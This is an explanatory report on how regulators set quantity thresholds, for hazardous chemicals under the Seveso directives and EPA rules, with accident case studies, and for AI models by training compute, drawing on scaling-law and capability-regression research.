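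The curve accounts for 90% of the variation between classes, but this overstates how well mass predicts deaths. Deaths per tonne would fall as 1/mass even if deaths had nothing to do with mass, because mass is the denominator, and averaging within classes hides the differences between accidents. Small accidents also tend to go unrecorded unless they kill someone, which makes small quantities look deadlier than they are. The true exponent for deaths could therefore be higher than 0.32.

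As a simpler test, Najjar ranked the accidents by quantity of material and by deaths, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.3 for all 101 accidents and 0.04 for transport accidents alone. One accident involving one tonne killed six people, while another involving 60 tonnes killed nobody.

A few disasters largely determine the averages. Of the 766 deaths in the largest size group, 650 came from one fire in 1984 at a liquefied gas terminal in a densely populated district of Mexico City. In the group from 14 to 144 tonnes, two transport accidents caused 461 of the 765 deaths. One was the 1978 explosion of a propylene road tanker beside a Spanish campsite, where the tanker's location mattered far more than whether it carried 20 tonnes or 40.

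### Testing the models with real chlorine

The physics describes only where the gas goes, so it can be right even when deaths are poorly predicted. The best test of the physics was Jack Rabbit II, a series of chlorine releases in 2015 and 2016 at Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in the Utah desert. The US Department of Homeland Security led the trials (Fox, Hanna and colleagues, 2021, *Overview of the Jack Rabbit II (JR II) Field Experiments*). An earlier series in 2010 released only one or two tons at a time, according to Hanna.

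The Jack Rabbit II team released 5 to 20 tons of chlorine from a pressurised tank in each of nine trials. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, had run its own models beforehand. *Dispersion model predictions of the Jack Rabbit II chlorine experiments* describes that modelling and the planned sensor layout, with arcs at distances from 200 metres to 11 km.

Afterwards, scientists in seven countries ran 17 models of heavy-gas dispersion for three of the trials and compared the results with the measurements. They all used the same figures for the release and the weather. The models included most of the best available internationally, according to the Finnish Meteorological Institute (2020).

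Modellers usually judge such results by the share of predictions that fall between half and double the measured concentration. A common rule of thumb is that a model is acceptable if at least half its predictions fall within that range. Many modellers accept 30% in built-up areas, where buildings disturb the wind.

The 17 models performed acceptably as a group, generally predicting peak concentration to within a factor of two and following its decline with distance. But at any given distance, the highest prediction was about 30 times the lowest, with the measured value somewhere between. The median prediction was within about 10% of the measured height of the cloud but about 50% too large for its width. Five or six models were consistently better than the rest. *DRIFT dispersion model predictions for the Jack Rabbit II model inter-comparison exercise* reports that DRIFT, the British regulator's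 model, met the usual criteria on the more reliable of two sets of measurements. Some sensors had saturated and could not record the highest concentrations.

Errors in concentration become smaller errors in distance. In earlier chlorine experiments, concentration fell roughly in proportion to the inverse square of distance between 200 metres and 3 km. At that rate, a model that is wrong by a factor of two in concentration is wrong by a factor of about 1.4 in distance, and models that disagree thirtyfold on concentration disagree five- or sixfold on distance. The inverse-square relationship also implies that the distance to a given concentration grows as the release rate to the power 0.5, which matches the exponent in the EPA's chlorine table. Within 200 metres, concentration fell more slowly, as the inverse of distance to the power 1.5, which implies an exponent of about 0.67.

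The trials were an easier test than a real emergency. The modellers knew how much chlorine had escaped, how fast, and in what wind, and the ground was flat desert. Plants and soil rich in organic matter react with chlorine and remove some of it from the air, but the desert removed very little. The largest release was also less than a quarter of the load of a typical American chlorine tank car.

### Graniteville

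A tank car of that size broke open in Graniteville, South Carolina, on 6 January 2005. At about 2:40 a.m., a freight train ran through a wrongly set switch and hit a parked train beside a textile mill. About 60 tons (54 tonnes) of the car's 90 tons of chlorine escaped. Nine people died, most of them workers at the mill. More than 500 went to hospital with breathing difficulties, and about 5,400 had to leave their homes.

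Marshall's index of 0.3 deaths per tonne would give 16 deaths for 54 tonnes of chlorine, so it was wrong by slightly less than a factor of two. At the Ypres rate of 30 deaths per tonne, the same amount would have killed about 1,600 people.

The EPA's worst-case method gives a distance rather than a number of deaths. If 54 tonnes escaped in ten minutes in a built-up area, scaling up from the 10-tonne figure with an exponent of 1/2 gives about 16 km to the EPA's endpoint, a level that should do no lasting harm. The 16 km circle was a cautious boundary for planning, but it would have been a very bad estimate of where people would die, because most of the dead had been working close to the tracks.

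No network of instruments recorded the cloud, so nobody can check a model's predicted concentrations against measurements the way they could in Utah. Hanna and colleagues instead compared six widely used models' predictions for three American rail accidents involving chlorine, including this one. The comparison can show how closely the models agree, but not which is right.

### Beirut

On 4 August 2020, ammonium nitrate exploded in a warehouse in the port of Beirut. About 2,750 tonnes had been there since 2014, after the authorities detained the ship carrying it. The explosion killed more than 200 people, injured about 7,000 and damaged much of the city.

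The quantity was on record, but the size of the explosion was much less certain. Engineers at the University of Sheffield timed the blast wave in videos and estimated that the explosion was equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT, with an upper limit of about 1,100. A tonne of ammonium nitrate usually produces the blast of 0.3 to 0.4 tonnes of TNT, so the whole stock would have produced roughly the upper limit. The central estimate implies that about half of the stock detonated. The FBI estimated that only about 550 tonnes of ammonium nitrate exploded, a fifth of the stock. Some of the rest may have burned or scattered, and some may have left the warehouse in earlier years.

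Because blast distance grows with the cube root of the explosive's mass, a fivefold disagreement about how much exploded changes the distance by a factor of only 1.7. By the EPA's blast equation, an explosion equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT produces an overpressure of 1 psi at about 1.35 km, and one equivalent to 1,100 tonnes produces it at about 1.75 km. Using the FBI's figure, that distance would be about 1 km.

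Beirut therefore supports using quantity as a warning. Anyone who knew the tonnage could have worked out that homes and hospitals lay within reach of an explosion, and Lebanese customs officials had asked repeatedly for permission to remove the stock. In the European Union, the stock would have exceeded the 2,500-tonne threshold that puts a site holding technical-grade ammonium nitrate in the upper tier. But nobody could have told from the tonnage whether the stock would ever explode, and it had been there for almost six years without doing so.

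### Buncefield

The models underestimated the danger at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London. Early on 11 December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed because its gauge had stuck and the switch meant to stop the flow did not work. More than 250,000 litres of petrol, about 185 tonnes, poured down the outside of the tank. That was only about 4% of the tank's capacity, and the depot had many other tanks.

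The falling petrol broke into droplets and evaporated, and the vapour spread well beyond the site as a low cloud in the cold, nearly still air. The official investigators initially estimated that the overpressure in nearby car parks reached about 700 to 1,000 millibars when the cloud ignited. A method in common use at the time would have given 20 to 50 millibars for such open ground, which is too low by a factor of at least 14. Later research suggested that dense trees and bushes along the lanes had sped up the flame, possibly enough to cause a detonation.

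Planners had treated a large pool fire as the worst credible accident at the depot and had not allowed for a vapour cloud explosion of this kind. A more accurate tonnage would not have corrected this error, because a worst-case estimate covers only the types of accident that planners consider.

Najjar's power law would give about 12 deaths for 185 tonnes, but the explosion killed nobody and injured 43 people. It wrecked offices on a neighbouring business park, which were almost empty at 6 a.m. on a Sunday.

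### Seveso

The July 1976 accident that gave the Seveso Directive its name is notorious for releasing dioxin, but only a few kilograms escaped. A reaction at the plant overheated, and several tonnes of hot vapour escaped through a vent, carrying the dioxin with it. Marshall puts the amount of dioxin at about 2 to 3 kg, though he cites other estimates as low as a quarter of a kilogram.

No one died at the time, but 733 people had to leave their homes semi-permanently, and restrictions on farming affected some 27,000. Farmers and officials slaughtered large numbers of animals, including 80,000 poultry. Hundreds of people had burns or chloracne, a skin disease typical of dioxin exposure. Marshall put the cost at about £70 million in 1976 prices. Researchers who followed the population for 25 years found more deaths than expected from cancers of the blood and lymphatic system in the two most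 contaminated zones.

Another Italian accident, two months after Seveso, shows that mass alone explains little of the damage. At Manfredonia, a column in an ammonia plant burst and scattered about 10 tonnes of arsenic compounds over 10 km². Doctors examined 200 people and found 30 cases of slight poisoning, and nobody died. The cleanup cost a little over £1 million. The accident released thousands of times the mass of poison released at Seveso but did about a seventieth of the financial damage, partly because the dioxin at Seveso persists in soil for years.

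Seveso also shows a problem with counting only the chemicals in stock. The runaway reaction made the dioxin, so an inspector checking the stock that morning would have found almost none. The current directive therefore also counts dangerous substances that an operator could reasonably foresee forming if a process went out of control.

### Worst cases and actual outcomes

Quantity can set an upper limit on harm even when it doesn't predict the outcome. The ammonium nitrate stored in Beirut could not have released more energy than it contained, and a 10-tonne tank cannot release 100 tonnes of chlorine. This limit helps regulators and analysts decide which sites need closer study, but it predicts outcomes poorly because most accidents stay far below it, and how far below can't be determined from tonnage.

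Weather accounts for part of the gap. The same release can cross a town or an empty field depending on wind direction, and stronger winds dilute it faster. Marshall lists the terms an analyst needs to estimate the dose at one place: the size and speed of the release, wind speed and direction, and the stability of the air, each with its own probability. The estimate can be no more accurate than the least certain of these terms.

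The number of people nearby can matter even more, since it ranges from none to thousands within the same distance and changes by the hour. People who worked near Buncefield were at home when it exploded, but the night shift was at work in Graniteville during the accident there. Najjar attributes the weak relationship between mass and deaths partly to missing data on how many people were nearby.

Emergency response comes last and is the hardest to measure, because nobody can observe the deaths it prevented. In the accidents covered by the first round of American filings, more than 220,000 people evacuated or sheltered indoors, and 153 people outside the workforce were injured. At Bogalusa, about 3,000 people left the area and more than 4,700 went to local hospitals, but no member of the public died. Some of the people who evacuated would have been safe anyway. But for a toxic gas, a closed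 window or an hour's warning can reduce a person's dose as much as a large cut in the tonnage would.

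## How the Seveso quantities were chosen

The formulas for blast, fire and toxic gas show how far away a given release can do a given amount of harm. To set a legal threshold, lawmakers also have to decide how much harm counts as a major accident, at what distance, and how many sites the authorities can supervise. In *The Seveso II experience in the application of generic substance criteria* (2009), Maureen Wood of the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, examined how European officials made these decisions for Seveso II, the 1996 directive. Some of the qualifying quantities came from engineering studies. Others came from accident history, politics or a wish to keep the number of sites manageable, and the quantities for toxic substances in general have no clear documented basis.

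### Marshall's and Bello's methods

The first Seveso directive relied mainly on a list of 180 named substances. The list made it clear which chemicals were covered, but keeping it complete was scientifically difficult and caused political disputes. Seveso II relied mainly on generic categories such as "toxic" and "extremely flammable", which cover any substance with the relevant properties. Each category needed a tonnage, and the Commission had paid for two studies of how to calculate one.

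Marshall, the engineer who compiled the figures for deaths per tonne, wrote the first in 1985. Marshall defined a threshold quantity as the mass of a substance that must be present before it can cause a major accident. Setting one was difficult because, in Marshall's words, "there is no single figure which can be used to express" a hazard's potential. For chlorine, estimates based on the number of lethal doses in a tank differ greatly from those based on deaths in past accidents.

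Marshall started from accident records and combined them with measures of how severe each hazard is. Bello and colleagues, Italian consultants who reported in 1989, started from deterministic models, which fix the details of an accident in advance and calculate its consequences. They then checked the results against past accidents. They found that toxic substances required sophisticated dispersion models. The results depended on the properties of the substance and on the assumed weather, terrain and obstacles, so different scenarios gave different thresholds.

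According to Wood, most of the quantities for the flammable and explosive categories can be traced, more or less, to Marshall's recommendations, but those for the toxic categories don't come from either study. The methods in both studies suited individual substances better than whole categories, because poisons differ in the concentration and exposure time that cause harm, in how they enter the body and in how long they persist. Wood's best guess is that experts picked cautious figures that would suit several important toxic substances on average, perhaps with past accidents or the size of the smallest containers in mind.

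The quantities also look more like the result of judgement than of calculation. In Annex I of the European Union's current directive, nine of the 21 hazard categories have the same two quantities, 50 and 200 tonnes. These categories include toxic substances, oxidising gases and liquids that catch fire on contact with air. Separate calculations for such different hazards would probably not produce the same two round numbers.

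### Exceptions for named substances

Seveso II also set individual quantities for about 50 named substances. Wood compares these with the quantities for the substances' categories and lists the reasons for the differences, taken mostly from a 1999 Commission report. The table shows some of them, with the lower-tier quantity before the slash and the upper-tier quantity after it.

| Substance | Quantity for its category (tonnes) | Quantity in Seveso II (tonnes) | Reason |
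|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 50 / 200 | 10 / 25 | Accident history |
| Methyl isocyanate | 5 / 20 | 0.15 (upper tier only) | The Bhopal accident |
| Phosgene | 5 / 20 | 0.3 / 0.75 | Unique properties, politics |
| Ethylene oxide | 10 / 50 | 5 / 50 | Politics |
| Methanol | 50 / 200 | 500 / 5,000 | Pragmatic |
| Liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) | 10 / 50 | 50 / 200 | To limit the number of sites |
| Petrol | 10 / 50 | 2,500 / 25,000 | Petroleum product |

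All seven of these special quantities survive in Seveso III.

The reduction for chlorine fits the accident record fairly well. At Marshall's 0.3 deaths per tonne, a release of 200 tonnes of chlorine would kill about 60 people, while one of 25 tonnes would kill seven or eight. Ammonia's upper-tier quantity is 200 tonnes, and at 0.02 deaths per tonne a release of that size would kill four. The special quantity therefore makes the estimated death toll for chlorine roughly similar to that for ammonia, although Marshall's figures come from only 28 accidents.

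In 1984 a release of methyl isocyanate, a toxic liquid used to make pesticides, killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The chemical's upper-tier quantity is about 130 times lower than that of the "very toxic" category it would otherwise belong to. One accident can show that a substance is able to kill on a large scale, but not whether the right figure is 0.15 tonnes or 1.5. Wood similarly says that, for the named list in general, accident history is a reasonable ground for including a substance but gives only limited evidence for a specific quantity.

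The exceptions for methanol, LPG and petrol go in the opposite direction. The Commission used "pragmatic" to mean covering a reasonable number of sites. It first proposed 50 and 200 tonnes for LPG and natural gas alone, to avoid bringing in too many sites. That would have been unfair to competitors who used other liquefied flammable gases, so the final entry extended the higher quantities to those gases too.

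Giving LPG its own entry with special quantities did not change how it explodes. By the EPA's blast equation, 150 tonnes of propane in a single tank could produce an overpressure of 1 psi 900 metres away. A site with such a tank is in the lower tier under the special quantities and does not need the safety report that the category's quantities would require by placing it in the upper tier.

Petrol has the largest exception in the table, with a lower-tier quantity of 2,500 tonnes. A lower-tier quantity of 10 tonnes would have covered filling stations all over Europe, and Wood considers it economically infeasible for them to meet the directive's full requirements. But the cloud that exploded at Buncefield came from about 185 tonnes of petrol, less than a tenth of petrol's actual lower-tier quantity.

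### Pentane and the cost of a sharp line

Even if the tonnage for each category is right, someone has to decide which category a substance belongs to. Pentane is a flammable liquid that European companies produce in large volumes. Under Seveso II, a liquid was "extremely flammable" if its flash point, the lowest temperature at which its vapour can ignite, was below 0 °C and its boiling point was 35 °C or below. Pentane boils at 35 °C or 36 °C, depending on the form and the test. Its official classification was "extremely flammable", but some suppliers used the higher figure in their safety data sheets and called it only "highly flammable".

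The qualifying quantities for the lower and upper tiers were 10 and 50 tonnes for an extremely flammable liquid, and generally 5,000 and 50,000 tonnes for a highly flammable one. A one-degree difference in boiling point could therefore change the lower-tier quantity by a factor of 500 and the upper-tier one by a factor of 1,000. A site with 60 tonnes of pentane was in the upper tier if the boiling point was taken as 35 °C and outside the directive if it was taken as 36 °C, although the pentane would burn in much the same way.

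Wood accepts that this is hard to justify scientifically, but argues that lawmakers need such cut-offs because the alternative is a very long list of exceptions. Seveso III keeps the earlier quantities for liquids that boil above and below 35 °C, but applies the stricter ones to any flammable liquid that a site keeps above its boiling point. The equivalent American rule uses a cut-off of 37.8 °C (100 °F). Pentane is clearly on one side of that cut-off, but other liquids will be close to it.

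Any sharp line will separate some substances that are nearly identical. How much this matters depends on how much the quantities change at the line. The quantities for "toxic" and "very toxic" substances differ by a factor of ten, so a borderline decision there matters far less than it does for pentane.

### Sites wrongly covered and wrongly left out

Wood calls it over-coverage when the directive covers a site that poses no major hazard, and under-coverage when it misses one that does. Chromium trioxide, a solid used in electroplating, is a possible case of over-coverage. In 2004 the European Union reclassified it from toxic to very toxic, which cut its qualifying quantities from 50 and 200 tonnes to 5 and 20. Some companies objected that the change could bring many electroplating workshops under the directive that were not major hazards. Even if they were right, the authorities could not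 exempt a substance from its category without new legislation.

The directive let a national authority shorten the safety report of an upper-tier site if the operator showed that a substance there could not create a major-accident hazard. This saved operators little work and did not help lower-tier sites. By 2009, authorities had approved only 12 such requests in the European Union, which then had about 8,500 sites under the directive.

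Gaps in the directive's coverage have usually come to light through accidents. In May 2000, a fireworks depot exploded in Enschede, the Netherlands. Investigators found that the directive's explosive categories, which came from general rules on labelling chemicals, did not properly describe the hazards of storing and transporting fireworks. Lawmakers replaced those categories with the ones used for transporting dangerous goods. They also required operators to count a firework's whole weight if its explosive content was unknown. According to Wood, experts set the resulting thresholds largely by judgement rather than modelling.

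In September 2001, ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser factory in Toulouse, France. The directive then had two entries for the substance, which left out some dangerous compositions and grouped together others with quite different hazards. A 2003 amendment increased the number of entries to the present four.

Lawmakers wanted to cover only carcinogens that could cause cancer after a single exposure, as might happen in an accident. A working group found very little data on short exposures and could not confirm that any substance had this effect. It instead screened 73 substances for highly potent carcinogens that persist in the body, and recommended adding seven to the list. In Seveso III, the quantities for listed carcinogens are 0.5 and 2 tonnes.

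National governments may add sites to the directive's scope but may not remove any, so the system tends to cover too many sites rather than too few. Wood defends this as precaution. The paper describes individual cases but does not estimate how many sites the directive wrongly covers or misses, so it cannot show whether the balance between these errors is right.

### Carrying the old numbers into Seveso III

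The European Union had an opportunity to recalculate the quantities when it adopted a new international system for classifying chemicals, which forced it to rewrite Annex I. Gyenes (2011), in *Application of GHS Substances Classification Criteria for the Identification of Seveso Establishments*, reports that the expert group preparing the change aimed mainly to avoid reducing the existing level of protection and to avoid extending the directive unnecessarily. Both aims took the old coverage as the standard, so the experts mostly matched each old category to the closest new one and kept the old tonnage, a method Gyenes calls "straight translation".

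Translation worked for flammable gases but not for poisons, because the old and new toxicity categories had different boundaries. The group discussed this problem at six meetings. Members of the group also acknowledged that solids that catch fire on contact with air pose practically the same hazard as liquids that do. The group still recommended leaving the solids out, partly because the directive had not covered them before. The final directive includes them, with the same thresholds of 50 and 200 tonnes as the liquids.

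For flammable aerosols, such as spray cans, the group compared two sets of quantities. One depended on whether the can contained a highly flammable gas or liquid, and the other on the can's official flammability class. The group chose the first set, partly to limit the burden on industry and partly because warehouses did not record the flammability class.

Costs also influenced the wider revision. In its *Impact assessment study into possible options for amending the Seveso II Directive* (2010), the Danish consultancy COWI looked at new quantities for hydrogen, heavy fuel oil, aerosols and sodium hypochlorite, the main ingredient of bleach. It found no major change with clear benefits. COWI also considered stricter duties for operators. It could estimate the cost of most of these duties but not the gain in safety, and it called how to weigh the two a political decision.

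### How the EPA derived its thresholds

American law required the EPA to explain how it set its thresholds, so their origin is much better documented. EPA's *List of Regulated Substances and Thresholds for Accidental Release Prevention* (1994) covered 77 toxic substances, 63 flammable ones and a class of high explosives. Canada later adopted the method, and the Government of Canada's *Rationale for list of regulated substances under Canadian Environmental Protection Act* sets out the calculation. For toxic substances, the EPA computed an index:

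index = IDLH / V

IDLH stands for "immediately dangerous to life or health". It is the highest concentration, here in milligrams per litre of air, from which a person could escape within 30 minutes without lasting harm or symptoms that would hinder the escape. V represents how readily the substance gets into the air. It is 1 for a gas, and for a liquid the EPA estimated it from evaporation:

V = 1.6 × MW^0.67 / (T + 273)

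MW is the molecular weight and T the boiling point in degrees Celsius. A low index means a substance that is highly toxic, gets into the air easily, or both. The EPA then converted ranges of the index into thresholds:

| Index | Threshold (pounds) | Threshold (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 500 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 2,500 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 5,000 | 2.3 |
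| 0.3 to 1 | 10,000 | 4.5 |
| 1 to 10 | 15,000 | 6.8 |
| 10 and above | 20,000 | 9.1 |

Chlorine is a gas, and its IDLH at the time was 30 parts per million, or 0.087 milligrams per litre. Its index is therefore 0.087 and its threshold 2,500 pounds. Ammonia, with an IDLH of 500 parts per million, has an index of 0.35 and a threshold of 10,000 pounds.

Methyl isocyanate is more toxic than chlorine by this measure, with an IDLH of 0.047 milligrams per litre. But it is a liquid that boils at 39 °C, so its V is only 0.077. Its index is 0.61, which gives it the same threshold as ammonia, 4.5 tonnes, or 30 times the Seveso quantity. The EPA started from the substance's ordinary properties, and its formula treats the liquid as a pool evaporating on the ground. European lawmakers started from the accident at Bhopal, where a reaction with water heated the liquid.

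The index only ranks the substances. The amounts in pounds come from practical considerations. A drum holds about 500 pounds, and 20,000 pounds is a typical quantity for a company to handle. For an earlier emergency-planning list, the EPA had used the same kind of ranking with amounts from 1 to 10,000 pounds. For the 1994 rule, the agency first proposed a maximum of 10,000 pounds, then doubled it after companies and others commented. The final thresholds were higher than the proposed ones for 71 of the 77 toxic substances.

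The thresholds also vary less than the physics would suggest. The Canadian document says that threshold quantities within a category should cause the same degree of harm. In the plume equation, two gases reach their dangerous concentrations at the same distance only if the amounts released are proportional to those concentrations. The index rises a thousandfold between the first cut-off in the table and the last, but the threshold rises only 40-fold from the top row to the bottom. Relative to the most hazardous substances, less hazardous ones therefore have lower thresholds than equal harm would require.

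The EPA also tried calculating thresholds directly from a dispersion model. It worked out how much of each substance would have to escape over 30 minutes for the concentration 100 metres away to reach the IDLH. The quantities differed about a hundredfold between moderate and extreme weather. Bello and colleagues had found the same dependence on the scenario. The agency decided not to use this method.

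For flammable substances, the EPA set a single threshold of 10,000 pounds. Past accidents suggested that smaller vapour clouds were unlikely to explode, and the agency calculated that a cloud of that size could kill people 100 metres away if it detonated. For high explosives, it based the threshold on the mass that would produce an overpressure of 3 psi at 100 metres, which is about 5,000 pounds by the cube-root blast law. This threshold is the one most clearly derived from physics, but the EPA still had to choose the pressure and the distance. More than 100 commenters, mainly distributors and users of explosives, objected that other agencies already regulated them. The EPA's *List of Regulated Substances and Thresholds for Accidental Release Prevention; Amendments* (1998) removed explosives from the list.

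The US Code of Federal Regulations also exempts flammable substances that a company uses as fuel or a retailer sells as fuel, whatever the amount. A tank of propane for heating can therefore be exempt while an identical tank for making chemicals is not.

Unlike the European Union, the EPA counts towards a threshold the amount in a "process", meaning vessels that are connected or close enough together to be involved in the same release. It rejected using the total on the site because separate buildings may hold quantities that could never escape together. It also rejected adjusting thresholds for local population or safety equipment because no method of doing so would work uniformly across the country. It left those factors to each company's hazard assessment. The EPA warned that amounts below a threshold can still be dangerous, and American law imposes a general duty to prevent accidental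 releases of extremely hazardous substances in any quantity.

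## How much of a model's capability its training compute explains

Physics relates the size of a chemical release to the distance it reaches, but there is no comparable theory for training compute and what a model can do. Researchers have instead fitted the relationship to records of existing models. On average, models trained with more compute score higher, but models trained with the same compute differ so much that one well below a legal threshold can match one above it.

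### From compute to prediction error

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its error, called the loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/10 would have a loss of 2.3. Researchers also express loss as perplexity, e^loss, which would be 10 for that model.

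In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of training compute, which makes a straight line on a logarithmic plot:

log(loss) = a + b × log(C)

The slope b is negative and small. If it were −0.05, ten times the compute would reduce the loss by about 11%. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), such "scaling laws" are commercially valuable because a developer can estimate how much a larger training run will improve a model before paying for the run.

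In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues separated the effects of parameters (N) and training tokens (D):

L = F + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, and F is the part of it that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so it determines the product of N and D but not their ratio. If a developer trains a huge model on too few tokens, the last term is large and the model is worse than the same compute could have produced.

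Both laws describe models that share a recipe, meaning the same design, data and training methods. For such models, compute can also predict practical ability well. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared the "time horizons" of models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time. Unlike a test score, it has natural units, so a power law makes sense. One slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within them, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The figure rose to 95% when the researchers adjusted for how well each model's compute was split between parameters and tokens. They don't treat this as decisive, because it covers only two families and the line flattens somewhat at the top.

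A regulator, however, has to apply one threshold to models from many companies with different recipes.

### From prediction error to test scores

Even a precise forecast of loss would leave a regulator unsure what a model can do. Loss is an average over every token, including commas and common words, while a chemistry exam tests only a small part of what a model has learned. A weak model's loss can also fall for a long time before the model does better than guessing on a multiple-choice test, and a model that already scores 98% has almost no room to raise its score.

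Post-training loosens the connection further, because it can raise scores a great deal without changing the pre-training loss. Two leading developers published figures in late 2026 that show how much. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released OpenAI's losses and argued that developers should adopt perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, replied with that company's losses. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength after pre-training, but that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes next. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these examples from the reply, with scores on a capability index:

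| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss (approximate) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but only the third-highest capability score. The other three have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by up to 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, and they score 130, 133 and 140.

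Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, show a similar pattern. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examines open-weight reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. With the base model's perplexity (a measure of how well it predicts text) held fixed, their scores on another capability index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). About half of the progress therefore came from something other than better prediction of text.

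A developer could also make its model's loss look worse without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z occurred.

### A regression on 809 models

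A regulator cares about how training compute relates to test scores, regardless of how it affects loss. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) measured this relationship in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their main test was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Most of the scores came from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The researchers collected training token counts by hand and calculated compute as 6 × N × D.

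They then fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

Here y is the model's score as a fraction, corrected for guessing. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which has no floor or ceiling, so a straight line can fit it. The period term captures progress shared by the whole field, and the developer term captures lasting differences between companies, the "secret sauce" of the title. The last term is the variation between individual models that the other terms don't explain.

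The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. A model that scored 30% would then score about 49%, and one that scored 80% would score about 90%. The estimate is not very precise, since its standard error of 0.19 implies a range from about 0.4 to 1.2. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, which are closer to the legal thresholds, β is only 0.47, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 80% to about 86%.

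Mertens and colleagues next asked how much of the variation in scores each term explains. The terms overlap, because the companies with the most compute may also have the best methods, so they used a Shapley decomposition. This adds the terms to the equation in every possible order and averages the improvement from each.

| Models | Training compute | Period and developer | Left over for individual models |
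|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 32% | 21% | 47% |
| 122 from ten major developers | 45% | 19% | 36% |

Across all the models, compute explains about a third of the variation in capability, and differences between individual models explain nearly half. Many of the models have the same compute because they share a base model. In the leaderboard data, 770 of the models derive from 211 base models, which companies and hobbyists fine-tuned in different ways. Among major developers, compute explains 45% of the variation, partly because that sample leaves out many small and unusual projects.

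The researchers converted the leftover term into compute to measure how much individual models differ. A model that scores as well as a typical model trained with ten times its compute is ten times as efficient. Among models from the ten major developers, one at the 90th percentile of efficiency is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. The researchers had already removed the average differences between companies and between periods, so this gap is between models that the same company released at about the same time. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition math problems, the gap is a factor of 186.

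Companies also differ greatly in how much capability they get from the same amount of training compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Microsoft's figure comes mainly from small models, and Mertens and colleagues found weak evidence that developers of smaller models are more efficient in general.

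Some of the spread probably reflects choices that matter little for safety, such as specialising a model in one field at the expense of others. Some must also come from errors in the compute figures, since overstating a model's compute makes it look less efficient than it is. For example, the researchers list DeepSeek V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the rule of thumb gives for all 671 billion of its parameters and its 14.8 trillion training tokens. But the model activates only about 37 billion parameters for each token, and counting only those gives about 10^24.5 FLOP, which is below the European threshold of 10^25.

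### Why compute matters more at the frontier

The same study reports that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance among frontier models, the best of their time. This is compatible with the 32% share and the 41-fold spread because the figures measure different things.

The frontier figure comes from splitting up the scores of individual models. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. For each model, the researchers added up the terms of the equation and calculated the share that came from compute, which was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. These percentages don't measure how much of the variation among models compute explains.

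The change from one to the other is easier to interpret. The log-odds rose by 2.5 in total:

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by the whole field | +0.7 |
| Difference between the two companies | +0.3 |
| Difference between the two individual models | −1.3 |

The rows add up to slightly more than 2.5 because of rounding. Compute alone would have raised the score by more than the actual increase, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model, which offset some of the gain. By the researchers' figures, it used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, so a 41-fold difference in efficiency is small by comparison. Between two models with similar compute, the same 41-fold difference accounts for almost all of the difference in their scores. Similarly, age explains most of the difference in height between toddlers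 and teenagers, but very little of the difference between children in one school class.

The figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate, because OpenAI has not published the number of parameters or tokens. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute came from such estimates. Compute was still the largest contributor to progress at the frontier, although its contribution fell from 2.9 to 1.5.

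The share of variation that compute explains therefore depends on how widely compute varies in the sample. In this sample, a model at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as one at the 5th. The models a threshold has to sort differ much less in compute. Suppose models are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over a tenfold range such as 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP. With the 41-fold spread in efficiency, compute would explain only about 17% of the variation in their log-odds, even if all the developers were equally good. A compute threshold reliably separates very small models from very large ones, but it is much less reliable for models near the threshold.

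### The best score a given amount of compute allows

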